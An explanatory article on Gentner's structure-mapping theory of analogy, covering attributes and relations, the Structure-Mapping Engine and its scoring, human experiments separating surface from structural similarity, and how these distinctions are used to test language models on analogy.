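# Surface and structural similarity in analogy: using Gentner's structure-mapping theory to test language models

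## What is the difference between surface and structural similarity?

An analogy carries knowledge from one case to another because the two cases have relations in common. Teachers explain electric current by comparing it to flowing water, and physicists once explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system. The parts of an atom and the parts of the solar system relate to one another in similar ways, even though the two look different. Psychologists call a shared system of relations structural similarity, whatever objects the two cases contain. Surface similarity is resemblance in the objects themselves, in their properties, or in isolated events.

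The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave the distinction its best-known form. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) argued that people interpret an analogy by carrying over the relations between objects from one case to the other, but not most of the objects' own properties. Her definition has hardly changed since. Her encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Researchers now apply her distinction to language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models complete many analogies correctly, but their answers alone don't reveal how they do it.

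### Objects, attributes and relations

Gentner writes down a person's knowledge of a situation as a set of objects and a set of statements about them. Each statement has a predicate, in capitals, and one or more arguments in brackets. Part of what most people know about the solar system looks like this:

- YELLOW(sun)
- ATTRACTS(sun, planet)
- REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)
- CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)]

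YELLOW takes one argument, so it is an attribute, a property of a single object. ATTRACTS and REVOLVES-AROUND take two, so they are relations. The order of the arguments matters, since a planet revolving around a sun is different from a sun revolving around a planet. CAUSE also takes two arguments, but they are statements instead of objects, so it is a higher-order relation, a relation between relations.

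In the sentence "The hydrogen atom is like our solar system," the solar system is the base (many writers say "source"), the familiar case that the speaker draws on, and the atom is the target, the case to which the speaker applies it. A hearer pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, then substitutes the target objects into statements about the base. REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) becomes REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus). The hearer can also transfer the causal statement and infer that the electron revolves because the nucleus attracts it. The hearer does not transfer YELLOW(sun) and infer that the nucleus is yellow. In general, a relation R(b₁, b₂) in the base becomes R(t₁, t₂) in the target, while an attribute A(b₁) is dropped. Some relations are dropped too, because people prefer connected systems of relations to isolated ones, a preference that Gentner calls systematicity.

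The distinction between attributes and relations is less firm than it looks in the notation. Gentner counts a comparison as a relation only if both of its terms belong to the situation under discussion, as in LARGER-THAN(sun, planet). LARGE(sun) also seems to involve a comparison, since a large star and a large mouse are very different sizes. But Gentner treats LARGER-THAN(sun, typical star) as an attribute of the sun, because the typical star is not part of the situation. She also grants that a logician could rewrite any relation as a one-place predicate. The notation models how people construe a situation, so an experimenter has to make assumptions about what those people are thinking.

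There is some direct evidence that people attend to relations when they interpret comparisons. Gentner reports studies in which participants wrote out what comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" meant to them, and judges who did not know the theory classified each statement as an attribute or a relation. The interpretations consisted mostly of relations, but the same participants' descriptions of single objects did not. Participants also gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written the most relational information. This last result is a correlation, and people may have more to write about comparisons they already like.

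### Kinds of comparison

With the two types of predicate in hand, Gentner can sort comparisons by what the two cases have in common.

| Kind of comparison | Attributes in common | Relations in common | Gentner's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | The K5 solar system is like our solar system. |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like our solar system. |
| Abstraction | Few | Many | The atom is a central force system. |
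| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun. |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system. |

Analogy and abstraction have the same entries in the table but differ in the base. The solar system contains a particular sun, whose colour and temperature the hearer must discard. A "central force system" contains only a central object and a peripheral one, so the hearer has almost nothing to discard.

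The rows differ by degree. Gentner calls the contrast between analogy and literal similarity "a continuum, not a dichotomy": when two cases share relations, each additional shared attribute makes the comparison more literal. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, point out that even an electron and a planet are both round, though alike in little else. Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, plot the kinds of similarity in a space with shared attributes on one axis and shared relations on the other. Metaphors are spread across this space. "A moon like a silver coin" relies on shared attributes, while a comparison of two lovers to twin compasses relies on shared relations. Gentner and Markman also argue that people judge ordinary similarity and understand analogies by the same process, lining up the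 relations in the two cases.

A single learner can move through several of these kinds. Gentner and the computer scientist Ken Forbus watched someone try to work out how water behaves in a pipe that narrows. He first thought of water in a narrowed hose, which is close to literal similarity. Later he thought of a train that speeds up or slows down, and of balls that hit walls and transfer their momentum. Finally, he stated a general law, Bernoulli's principle, that the water's velocity rises and its pressure falls in the constriction. This is an informal observation of one person, and Gentner offers it as a conjecture about learning. She proposes that close resemblances come to mind easily but teach little, because the two cases share so many features that the learner cannot tell which features matter.

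### Why counting shared features does not explain analogy

A simpler theory would do without the two types of predicate. One could list the features of each case and say that the more features the lists have in common, the better the comparison. The psychologist Amos Tversky had proposed a precise version of this in 1977 for similarity in general, which he called the contrast model:

s(A, B) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

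A ∩ B is the set of features that A and B share, A − B is the set that only A has, and B − A is the set that only B has. The function f measures how much each set counts, and the Greek letters are weights. Gentner accepts that counting features this way works reasonably well for literal similarity, but she uses an example from arithmetic to show that it fails for analogy.

The analogies 3:6::2:4 ("3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4") and 3:6::200:400 are equally good, because in every pair the second number is twice the first. By most accounts, 3 has more features in common with 2 than with 200, since 3 and 2 are both small and have one digit. But these other similarities don't make the first analogy better.

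Batteries and reservoirs are structurally similar because both store potential energy and release it to power other systems. Whether both are cylindrical has no bearing on the analogy. The computer scientists Peter Turney and Michael Littman gave a verbal example in *Corpus-based Learning of Analogies and Semantic Relations*: traffic is to street as water is to riverbed. WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, classifies traffic as a kind of group and water as a physical thing, yet traffic flows down a street much as water flows down a riverbed.

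Even if a list of features includes relations, counting shared features can't capture structural similarity unless the list also records which object fills which role. Gentner and Markman give the example 1:3::3:9. A count of features would pair the two 3s because they are identical, but the analogy pairs the 1 in the first ratio with the 3 in the second, and the 3 in the first with the 9. They call this a cross-mapping, a comparison in which similar objects play different roles.

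### Language models, embeddings and cosine similarity

In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which its developers set by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. To answer a question, the model continues the question's text with tokens it calculates to be probable.

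Such a model represents words and passages as embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of the same textbook illustrates this with counts of how often a word appears near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. The counts are (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". Cosine similarity compares two lists by treating them as vectors and measuring the cosine of the angle between them, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|), which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and about 0.02 for "cherry" and "information".

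Cosine similarity gives one number for the whole comparison, so it does not pair the sun with the nucleus or the planet with the electron. It can be high for words that merely appear together, and two passages about planets may score high even if different things happen in them.

### Three meanings of "surface"

When researchers suspect a language model of relying on surface similarity, they may mean similar objects, shared wording, or familiarity from training. A model can depend on one of these and be insensitive to another, so "surface similarity" here always means similar objects, attributes and isolated events.

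*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of short stories as an example of an analogy. In one, a person looks back on the painful early days of a business and regrets nothing, because the hardship led to improvement. In the other, a young presenter in a small village meets one obstacle after another and grows stronger with each. The stories have matching plots but different settings. A third story, about a new business whose early troubles ruin the founder, would have more objects in common with the first story than the village story does. A model that judged it the better match would be relying on those shared objects.

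Shared wording is different from shared objects or shared relations. Gentner and Markman note that "Jupiter travels slower than Mercury" and "Jupiter moves slower than Mercury" state the same relation between the same objects, though the verbs differ. The same verb can also describe different relations, as when a planet revolves around the sun and a debate revolves around a tax. In practice, wording and objects are hard to separate. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests models with wrong answers that share many nouns with the original story, and stories with the same nouns usually contain the same sorts of objects. Rewording is a cleaner test because if only the phrasing changes, neither objects nor relations can account for a different answer. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), a review, cites work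 in which models came close to human accuracy but gave much more variable answers once the researchers changed the prompts or added distractions. Added distractions leave more room for other explanations than a change of phrasing does.

Familiarity depends on what was in the model's training data. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a model can answer who wrote *The Origin of Species* because its training text is full of questions with answers and of pages about Darwin, which makes "Charles" and then "Darwin" probable continuations. A model could complete an analogy in the same way. In her encyclopedia entry, Gentner says a key question about the GPT models, OpenAI's series of language models, is whether they were simply finding the correct answers in their training data. Familiarity can play a role even in letter puzzles, which offer few other cues. If abc changes to abd, what should lmn change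 to? Most people say lmo. The strings abc and lmn share no letters and have no meaning, but the order of the alphabet is about as familiar as any sequence in English.

The analogy between the atom and the solar system shows why controlling for surface similarity is not enough. It is a standard example of structural similarity, with few shared attributes and hardly any shared vocabulary. But it is a poor test item for a language model because it appears in textbooks, and the model may have learned the analogy from its training data.

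Resemblance and relations often lead to the same answer. Gentner's encyclopedia entry mentions an old problem, "horse is to donkey as wolf is to what?", which people would answer with "fox". A fox also resembles a wolf, so someone who had never looked at the horse and the donkey might give the same answer. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) reports that similarity between the third and fourth terms was the best overall predictor of completions by both people and models, perhaps because most strong analogies have both meaning and relations in common.

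Lee and colleagues checked for this kind of reply when they prepared their items. One example is "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the relation is book to author and the answer is George Orwell. They also gave each model a version without Jane Austen, and one that consisted only of "*1984* is to". If a model still produced the right name, they discarded the item because the model could reach the answer without reasoning from the first pair. A correct answer to such an item is not evidence that the model used the relation.

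## How does structure-mapping theory choose one mapping over another?

Any two situations have countless things in common. A spider's web and a fishing net both trap prey, and both stay still while the prey comes to them. Both are also smaller than the Taj Mahal, as Gentner and Markman point out, but nobody would count that as part of the analogy. A theory of analogy therefore has to explain why people pick some shared relations and ignore others. Structure-mapping theory does this with a few rules about the form of statements, and the rules are precise enough for a computer program to follow.

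### The mapping rules

In 1983 Gentner gave three rules for carrying statements about base objects (b₁, b₂ and so on) over to target objects (t₁, t₂ and so on):

1. Discard attributes.
2. Try to preserve relations.
3. To decide which relations to preserve, choose systems of relations. R′[R₁(b₁, b₂), R₂(b₃, b₄)] becomes R′[R₁(t₁, t₂), R₂(t₃, t₄)], where R′ is a higher-order relation such as CAUSE.

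The third rule is the systematicity principle. Gentner explains it with the atom and the solar system. The sun is more massive than a planet, and it is also hotter. MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(sun, planet) and HOTTER-THAN(sun, planet) have the same form, yet people carry over only the first. The reason is that mass belongs to a system that also includes distance, attraction and revolution:

F = G·mₛ·mₚ / R² = mₚ·aₚ = mₛ·aₛ

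Here F is the force between the sun and the planet, R is the distance between them, G is the gravitational constant, and m and a are the mass and acceleration of each body. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature does not appear in the equations, so making the planet hotter than the sun would change nothing else in the system. Gentner assumes that people can make this choice without knowing the equations, because a vague sense that force, mass and motion depend on one another is often enough.

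The rules refer only to the form of the statements. Suppose a teacher says "heat is like water" to explain how a warm house loses heat in winter. The hearer knows that a vessel of water can have a lid on top, and also that puncturing the vessel causes the water to flow out. The puncture is more useful to carry over, and the systematicity principle selects it because a higher-order relation connects it to the flow. Gentner does not add a rule that favours causal knowledge, because it would limit analogy too much. A rule that favours "appropriate" knowledge would be vague, and also wrong, since some analogies convey inappropriate ideas. Gentner compares this reliance on form to grammar, which lets a reader work out what "Man bites dog" means before deciding whether to believe it.

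### One-to-one correspondence and parallel connectivity

Two more constraints determine which pairings can go together. Under parallel connectivity, if two statements match, their arguments must also match, role by role. One-to-one correspondence allows each item in one case at most one partner in the other. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate both with a simple analogy: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky."

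The two statements are CHASE(Fido, Fluffy) and CHASE(Fluffy, Squeaky). Once a hearer has matched the two chases, parallel connectivity pairs the chasers, Fido with Fluffy, and the animals they chased, Fluffy with Squeaky. Also pairing Fluffy with Fluffy would give the Fluffy in each statement a second partner, even though the two match perfectly as objects.

The constraints also keep inferences unambiguous. If the hearer learns that Fluffy hid after Fido chased her, the analogy suggests that Squeaky hid too. If Fluffy corresponded to both Squeaky and herself, the hearer would not know whether to infer that Squeaky hid or that Fluffy did.

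### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a computer program, usually known as SME. The program takes a description of the base and a description of the target, and it returns possible mappings between them, each with a score and any inferences it suggests. (A separate model, MAC/FAC, covers how a past case comes to mind in the first place.)

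Their main example explains the flow of heat by comparing it to the flow of water. Water runs from a large beaker through a pipe into a small vial, and heat runs from warm coffee along a metal bar into an ice cube. The program receives these statements about the water:

- CAUSE[GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)), FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe)]
- GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial))
- LIQUID(water)
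- FLAT-TOP(water)

It receives these about the heat:

- GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube))
- FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)
- LIQUID(coffee)
- FLAT-TOP(coffee)

The heat description has no CAUSE because it represents a learner who knows that the coffee is warmer and that heat flows, but not that the first fact explains the second. PRESSURE, DIAMETER and TEMPERATURE are functions, which name a quantity instead of stating a fact. SME can pair one function with another, but it pairs relations and attributes only if they are identical.

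**Local matches.** SME first finds every pair of statements with the same predicate, then pairs their arguments. It ignores consistency at this stage. The target's one GREATER statement matches both of the base's, so TEMPERATURE is paired with PRESSURE and also with DIAMETER. The FLOW statements pair water with heat, while the LIQUID statements pair water with coffee. In all there are 14 pairings, and some of them contradict each other. (Falkenhainer and colleagues ran this example with the program's settings for literal similarity. With the settings for analogy, SME matches attributes only when they are part of some higher-order structure.)

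Next, SME groups each matched statement with the pairings that depend on it into a cluster, and checks that each cluster obeys the two constraints. If any of a statement's arguments have no match, SME removes that statement's match too. The comparison of pressures, the comparison of diameters and the flow each form a separate cluster, and the attributes form small clusters of their own.

**Merged mapping.** Finally, SME merges clusters that are consistent with one another. The pressures and the flow go together because CAUSE connects them in the base. The diameters cannot join them, since the coffee's temperature already has the beaker's pressure as its partner. The shared liquidity of water and coffee is excluded as well, because water already has heat as its partner. Three rival mappings remain:

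| What the mapping matches | Objects it pairs | Score | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure with temperature, flow with flow | beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube, water–heat, pipe–bar | 5.99 | The difference in temperature causes the flow of heat |
| Diameter with temperature | beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube | 3.94 | None |
| The attributes LIQUID and FLAT-TOP | water–coffee | 2.44 | None |

To find the inference, SME looks for base statements that are connected to the mapping but missing from the target. Here that is the CAUSE statement. Substituting the target's objects and quantities gives:

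CAUSE[GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)), FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)]

This is a candidate inference, a statement that the analogy suggests but does not prove. SME does not infer that the coffee is wider than the ice cube, because nothing connects the diameters to the rest of the mapping. If the target description had lacked the FLOW statement, SME would also have inferred the flow and created placeholder objects corresponding to the water and the pipe. *Constraints on analogical inference* (Markman, 1997) describes analogical inference as "copying with substitution and generation."

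SME contains no knowledge of physics that it could use to test the inference. It makes only a weak check of form. If the target includes the fact that the sun has more mass than the planet, SME discards an inference that the planet has more mass than the sun. Other programs or people have to determine whether an inference is true and whether it is useful.

Without the CAUSE statement in the base, the diameters in this example would fit with the flow just as well as the pressures do, and SME would not favor either. The choice also depends on what the learner is comparing. Falkenhainer and colleagues consider two objects of equal mass that differ in specific heat, the amount of heat needed to warm a given mass by one degree. Diameter would then enter the mapping, because a wider container holds more water, much as a material with a higher specific heat holds more heat. In early research, people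 usually wrote the descriptions by hand, so a good result depended partly on who wrote them.

The original version of SME generated every consistent combination of clusters. In the worst case, its computation grew with the factorial of the number of statements, though it was usually far less when the descriptions were rich in higher-order relations. According to Gentner and Forbus, SME now starts with the highest-scoring cluster and adds others that are consistent with it. This is much faster but doesn't guarantee the best mapping. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) extended SME to handle larger models of thinking. They argue that one-to-one mapping and systematicity apply to many mental processes, from visual perception to changes in people's concepts.

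SME aligns the two cases before it projects anything from one to the other. Some rival models first select a structure in one case and then look for it in the other. Gentner and Forbus describe an experiment with metaphors such as "Some salesmen are bulldozers," which makes little sense in reverse. When people had to judge within half a second whether such sentences were comprehensible, they accepted the forward and reversed versions equally often, although they rejected scrambled sentences. With 1.6 seconds, they strongly preferred the forward version. This fits a process that begins with a symmetrical alignment and projects inferences later.

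### How SME scores a mapping

The program in *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (SME) implements systematicity by passing support from each match down to the matches between its arguments. A pair of statements with the same predicate gets 0.5, and each match passes down 80% of its score. When a match has support x from one source and y from another, SME combines them as x + y − xy, so the total never exceeds 1. The score of the whole mapping is the sum of the scores of its matches.

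Suppose that two cases have three relations in common, R₁, R₂ and R₃, and that each match scores 0.5 when nothing connects the relations. If both cases also contain a CAUSE statement with all three relations as its arguments, the CAUSE match scores 0.5 and passes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to each of the three. Each relation's score then rises to 0.5 + 0.4 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7.

| Match | Unconnected | Joined by a cause |
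|---|---|---|
| CAUSE | – | 0.5 |
| R₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| R₂ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| R₃ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Part of the difference arises because the connected version has four matches instead of three. But a CAUSE that joins only two relations, for three matches in all, would still score 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.9. The calculation leaves out the objects, which would widen the gap because each relation passes 80% of its score to the objects it connects. In the water example, the pairing of pipe and bar scores 0.63 because only the flow relation supports it. The pairing of beaker and coffee scores 0.93 because the comparisons of pressure and diameter also support it.

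These numbers are not probabilities, and Falkenhainer and colleagues call the final summation simplistic. They also warn that anyone could make such a program produce the desired answer by adjusting its rules for each example. To avoid this, they used one fixed set of rules for each kind of comparison.

SME uses this scoring to choose between interpretations of a cross-mapping. Gentner and Markman give an example from the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who believed that a "motive power" travelling from the sun made the earth revolve around it. He conjectured that the earth might move the moon in the same way. This is a cross-mapping because the earth appears in both cases but in different roles. SME produces one interpretation that pairs the earth with itself and another that pairs the earth with the moon. The second scores higher because it preserves the whole causal system, even though the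 first matches identical objects.

### Tiered identicality

SME requires relations to be identical, even though people easily understand analogies between relations that are only alike. Gentner's 1983 paper gives a reason for this requirement. If relations only had to be similar, the theory would need to explain what makes them similar. Explaining it by the similarity of their components raises the same question about the components, and so on without end. Gentner avoids this regress by assuming that similar relations have some identical components.

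Gentner and Forbus call the current version of the rule tiered identicality. Identical relations match directly, and similar ones can match if a slightly more abstract relation captures what they have in common. Their example is "Fido raced around after Fluffy. Likewise, Mary repeatedly texted Fred." A hearer can recode both racing after someone and repeatedly texting someone as pursuing. PURSUE(Fido, Fluffy) then matches PURSUE(Mary, Fred), with Fido corresponding to Mary and Fluffy to Fred.

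The abstraction has to be small, because with enough abstraction almost any two relations would match. Chasing, feeding and selling, for example, are all ways of doing something to someone. Tiered identicality is also less purely formal than the other constraints, because it requires some knowledge of which concepts have a common core, and that can't be determined from the form of the statements.

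### Do people prefer connected systems?

A program's success does not show that people make the same choices. In *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, Clement and Gentner (1989) tested people's choices directly. They wrote pairs of passages about imaginary creatures and machines so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. The work appeared as a journal article in 1991.

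One base passage described the Tams, creatures that live on rocks and grind up minerals with their underbellies. It contained two key facts, each with a cause. A Tam sometimes stops using its underbelly because it has exhausted the minerals in one spot and has to move. A Tam also cannot live on a new rock, because its underbelly has adapted to the old one. The target passage described robots that gather data on planets with probes. It included two matching facts, that the robots sometimes stop using their probes and that the probes cannot function on a new planet, but only one of them had the same kind of cause as in the base.

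Each target had two versions. In one, the robots stopped because they had exhausted the data in one place, which matches the Tams, but they couldn't work on a new planet because their delicate probes would not survive the flight. In the other, the robots stopped because their computers overheated, but they couldn't work on a new planet because their probes had adapted to the old one, which matches the Tams. Each fact therefore had a matching cause in one version and a different cause in the other, so a preference for the fact itself could not explain the result. The presence of a causal link could not explain it either, since both facts had a cause in both passages.

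In the first experiment, 24 students read four such pairs and rated how well each key fact supported the analogy, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave facts with a matching cause an average of 6.28 and facts with a different cause 4.89. Another 24 students, who read only the target passages, rated the same facts almost equally important, with averages of 5.22 and 5.31. When the students who had read both passages had to choose one fact, they chose the one with the matching cause in 76 of 96 cases. In 56 of those 76, they cited the similar cause as their reason.

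The second experiment tested inference. Clement and Gentner removed both key facts from the target and asked 16 students to use the analogy to predict something new about it. The students predicted the fact that would follow from a matching cause in 53% of their answers, and the other fact in only 12%. Another 16 students, who saw only the target, predicted each fact 12% of the time.

In a third experiment, participants memorised the base passage and could not look back at it. The preference for the fact with the matching cause was weaker, at 53% to 22%, and it disappeared for one of the three passages, where many participants had misremembered the causes. Among the 14 who made no errors on a test of that passage, 50% predicted the fact with the matching cause and 28% predicted the other. The group is small, but the pattern makes sense because people can't use a causal structure they don't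 remember.

The experiments support a preference for connected matches, but people still gave some credit to isolated ones, rating them 4.89 out of 7. The experiments used few materials, and all the connections were causal. Clement and Gentner leave open whether a looser connection, such as two facts that regularly occur together, would have the same effect.

### Do goals guide mapping instead?

The psychologist Keith Holyoak proposed a different answer in 1985. On his pragmatic account, people use analogies to solve problems, and the parts of a mapping that matter are those that help them reach their goal. He defined structural and surface similarity by the same standard. A feature that two problems share is structural if it affects whether the person can reach a solution, and superficial if it does not. The distinction "hinges on the relevance of the property in question," so the same feature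 could be structural for one person and superficial for another.

The account has some appeal because it uses only one criterion, relevance, while structure-mapping uses systematicity to construct a mapping and then requires a separate check on whether the result is useful. It also explains why an engineer and a poet might interpret the same comparison differently.

Gentner and Clement (1988), in *Evidence for Relational Selectivity in the Interpretation of Analogy and Metaphor*, reply that people can understand an analogy without a prior goal, and often work out what it means before inferring what the speaker was trying to achieve. If a goal had to come first, an analogy could not lead to an unexpected discovery. The pragmatic account also cannot distinguish an analogy that is irrelevant to the problem from one that is unsound. Gentner and Clement acknowledge that Holyoak meant his account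 to cover only problem solving, and that he may since have moved towards a more structural view. But they argue that a theory with a separate mechanism for problem solving would be less general.

The study of the Tams and the robots supports this reply, because its participants had no problem to solve. In the first experiment they had to imagine defending the analogy in a debate, but this goal didn't favour either fact. The results show that people can select a mapping without a practical goal. Goals may still influence the choice when people have them, and Clement and Gentner don't claim otherwise. In real problems the two explanations are hard to separate, because the facts that matter to a goal usually belong to the same causal system.

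Gentner proposes that goals act before and after the mapping. Beforehand, they affect how a person construes the two cases, and so which statements can be matched. For example, someone who wants to know why coffee melts ice will think of the beaker's pressure, while someone who wants to know how much heat a marble can hold will think of its width. Afterwards, goals affect which inferences the person thinks are worth pursuing. The mapping process can therefore still work on form alone, but much of the choice between mappings depends on whatever determines how the person describes the cases.

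## How did experiments separate the two in people?

Resemblance and relations often lead to the same answer, so psychologists have invented stories and pictures that separate the two. Some experiments vary shared objects and shared relations independently. Others use cross-mappings, in which following the resemblance gives a different answer from following the relations.

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, varied objects and relations independently to find out what makes people judge a match to be good, and whether the same thing brings a past case to mind. Earlier research had often studied recall during problem solving, for instance with the radiation problem, a puzzle about destroying a tumour. But a person who recalls an old story and decides that it won't help may never mention it, so the results mixed recall with judgement. Much of this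 research also used few stories, often one to four. Gentner and colleagues wrote up to 20 sets of stories and asked participants to recall them without giving them a problem to solve.

### Karla the hawk

The best-known set of stories has a base story about Karla, an old hawk. A hunter shoots at her with crude arrows that have no feathers, and misses. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and offers him a few, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Four variants of this story differ in whether they share its objects and whether they share its higher-order relations, here the causal structure of the plot.

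| | Same higher-order relations | Different higher-order relations |
|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | Literal match: a sportsman's featherless bolts miss Zerdia, an eagle. She gives him some tailfeathers, and he promises never to attack eagles again. | Surface match: Zerdia the eagle gives a sportsman some tailfeathers so that he will promise not to attack eagles. He shoots her anyway, and the bolt has her own feathers on it. |
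| Different objects | Analogy: Zerdia is a small country that makes computers. Its neighbour Gagrach attacks, but the missiles miss. Zerdia offers to sell Gagrach some computers, and Gagrach promises never to attack again. | Events-only match: Zerdia sells Gagrach a supercomputer so that Gagrach will promise not to attack. Gagrach attacks anyway, and Zerdian supercomputers guide its missiles. |

Every story contains much the same events: an attack, a transfer of something valuable and a promise. Gentner and colleagues call these first-order relations because they link objects rather than other relations. The plots differ in how the events depend on one another. Karla's gift follows a failed attack and wins her safety, while the eagle in the surface match gives her feathers first and is then killed with them.

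All the pairs share their events, so a reader who noticed only that both stories contain an attack and a promise could not tell the analogy from the events-only match. Noticing that both stories contain causes would not help either. The reader has to keep track of which event causes which, because "A causes B, and B causes C" has the same structure as "x causes y, and y causes z," but not the same as "x causes y, and z causes y."

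Gentner and colleagues also avoided repeating words between the base story and its variants, except for function words and a few connectives that had no good substitute. They used synonyms or closely related words, so the hunter became a sportsman and the arrows became bolts. Otherwise a participant might have recalled the base story because of a repeated word, and the experiment would have measured shared wording instead of shared objects. They changed proper names too, so all four variants use the name Zerdia and none mentions Karla.

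### Judging a match and recalling it

In the second and most complete experiment, 36 students at the University of Illinois read 20 base stories mixed with 12 unrelated ones. A week later they read 20 new stories, each a variant of one base story, with five of each kind. The students wrote down any earlier story that a new one brought to mind, in as much detail as they could. Two judges scored these accounts from 0 to 5 without knowing which kind of variant the student had read. A score of 2 or more, which required some important elements of the original, counted as recall.

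Other students read the stories in pairs and did not have to remember them. One group of 20 rated each pair's soundness, meaning how well they could infer what is true of one story from the other. The instructions asked them to imagine reading all of the first story but only the beginning of the second, and to consider the match sound if they could predict the rest with reasonable accuracy. Another 20 students rated how similar the stories were overall. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 5.

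| Kind of match | Objects shared | Higher-order relations shared | Soundness | Similarity | Base stories recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal match | Yes | Yes | 4.41 | 4.50 | 56% |
| Analogy | No | Yes | 4.16 | 4.09 | 12% |
| Surface match | Yes | No | 2.70 | 3.40 | 53% |
| Events-only match | No | No | 2.58 | 2.88 | 9% |

Comparing the conditions separates the effects of objects and relations. Shared higher-order relations raised soundness by 1.58 points when the objects differed and by 1.71 when they were similar. Similar objects raised soundness by only 0.12 points without these shared relations and 0.25 with them, and neither difference was statistically significant. Similar objects did improve recall, by 44 percentage points with or without the shared relations, while the shared relations improved it by only 3, which was not significant.

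Across all 80 pairs of stories, Gentner and colleagues also found almost no linear correlation (0.008) between a pair's soundness and how often students recalled its base story. This counts against the idea that a single kind of similarity governs both recall and judgments of soundness. If it did, students would have recalled the base story more often for pairs that people rated as sound.

An earlier experiment with 30 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a similar split between soundness and recall, with a correlation of 0.15. It used 18 sets of stories and no literal matches. Analogies scored 4.40 for soundness, and students given them recalled 44% of the base stories. The figures were 2.80 and 78% for surface matches, and 2.74 and 25% for events-only matches. Matching plots did help recall in this experiment, since analogies beat events-only matches by 19 points.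 Similar objects helped more, and did so in both experiments, whereas the evidence that higher-order relations help recall is mixed. Gentner notes in her encyclopedia entry that researchers later disputed the general claim that recall depends on surface similarity.

### Other explanations for the split

The first experiment's instructions described a poor match as "superficial," which might have led students to discount shared objects. For the second experiment, Gentner and colleagues removed that description and asked only about prediction. They also gave the old instructions to a separate group of 20, and the pattern was the same, with scores of 4.26 for literal matches, 4.01 for analogies, 3.10 for surface matches and 2.87 for events-only matches.

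Students recalled far fewer base stories from the analogies than from the surface matches, even though they rated the analogies as more similar to their base stories, so overall similarity doesn't seem to explain the difference in recall. Across the 80 pairs, rated similarity had a correlation of only 0.17 with recall, compared with 0.69 with soundness. People's ordinary sense of similarity was therefore closer to their judgement of an analogy than to their memory, though unlike soundness it also rose when the objects were alike.

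A third experiment addressed the possibility that readers of a surface match had filled in the missing plot themselves. Someone who reads that one country invaded another can easily think of the usual reasons for an invasion, and those reasons might have reminded them of the base story. Gentner and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of stories with similar objects but almost no events or causes in common. In one base story, a small country conquers another and then loses everything to a warlike neighbour. In its objects-only match, three neighbouring countries compete for tourists until a hurricane bankrupts them all.

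Students recalled 17% of the base stories from objects-only matches and 7% from analogies. Objects-only matches gave them little from which to reconstruct the plot, so similar objects must be able to prompt recall without a shared plot. Similar objects were much more effective when the stories also shared events, as in ordinary surface matches, which prompted recall 52% of the time. Soundness ratings were again higher when the stories shared more relations, at 3.85 for analogies, 2.38 for surface matches and 1.76 for objects-only matches.

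A fourth experiment tested whether students had never taken in the plots or had forgotten them within the week. In it, 27 students read the base stories and returned a week later for a recognition test, in which they chose which of two new stories better matched one they had read. For 14 students, the choice was between a literal match and a surface match. Both had similar objects, so students could tell them apart only by remembering the plot. They picked the literal match 82% of the time, so they still remembered the plots. The other 13 students chose between an analogy and an events-only match and picked the analogy 55% of the time, about what they would get by guessing. Presumably they remembered the plots just as well, but without similar objects the new stories did not remind them of the old ones.

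### Modelling both results

Gentner and colleagues also tested whether SME would reproduce these results. They described nine of the sets in symbols and ran the program with its settings for analogy. It scored the analogy above the surface match in all nine. Across the sets, the size of the gap between the two scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the gap in people's soundness ratings. The sample was small, and the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves.

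Gentner and colleagues modelled recall with MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen." Its first stage represents each story as a list of how many times each predicate occurs, with no record of what each predicate connects. It scores the similarity of two lists by their dot product. The best match and any others scoring within 10% of it go to the second stage, where SME aligns their relations.

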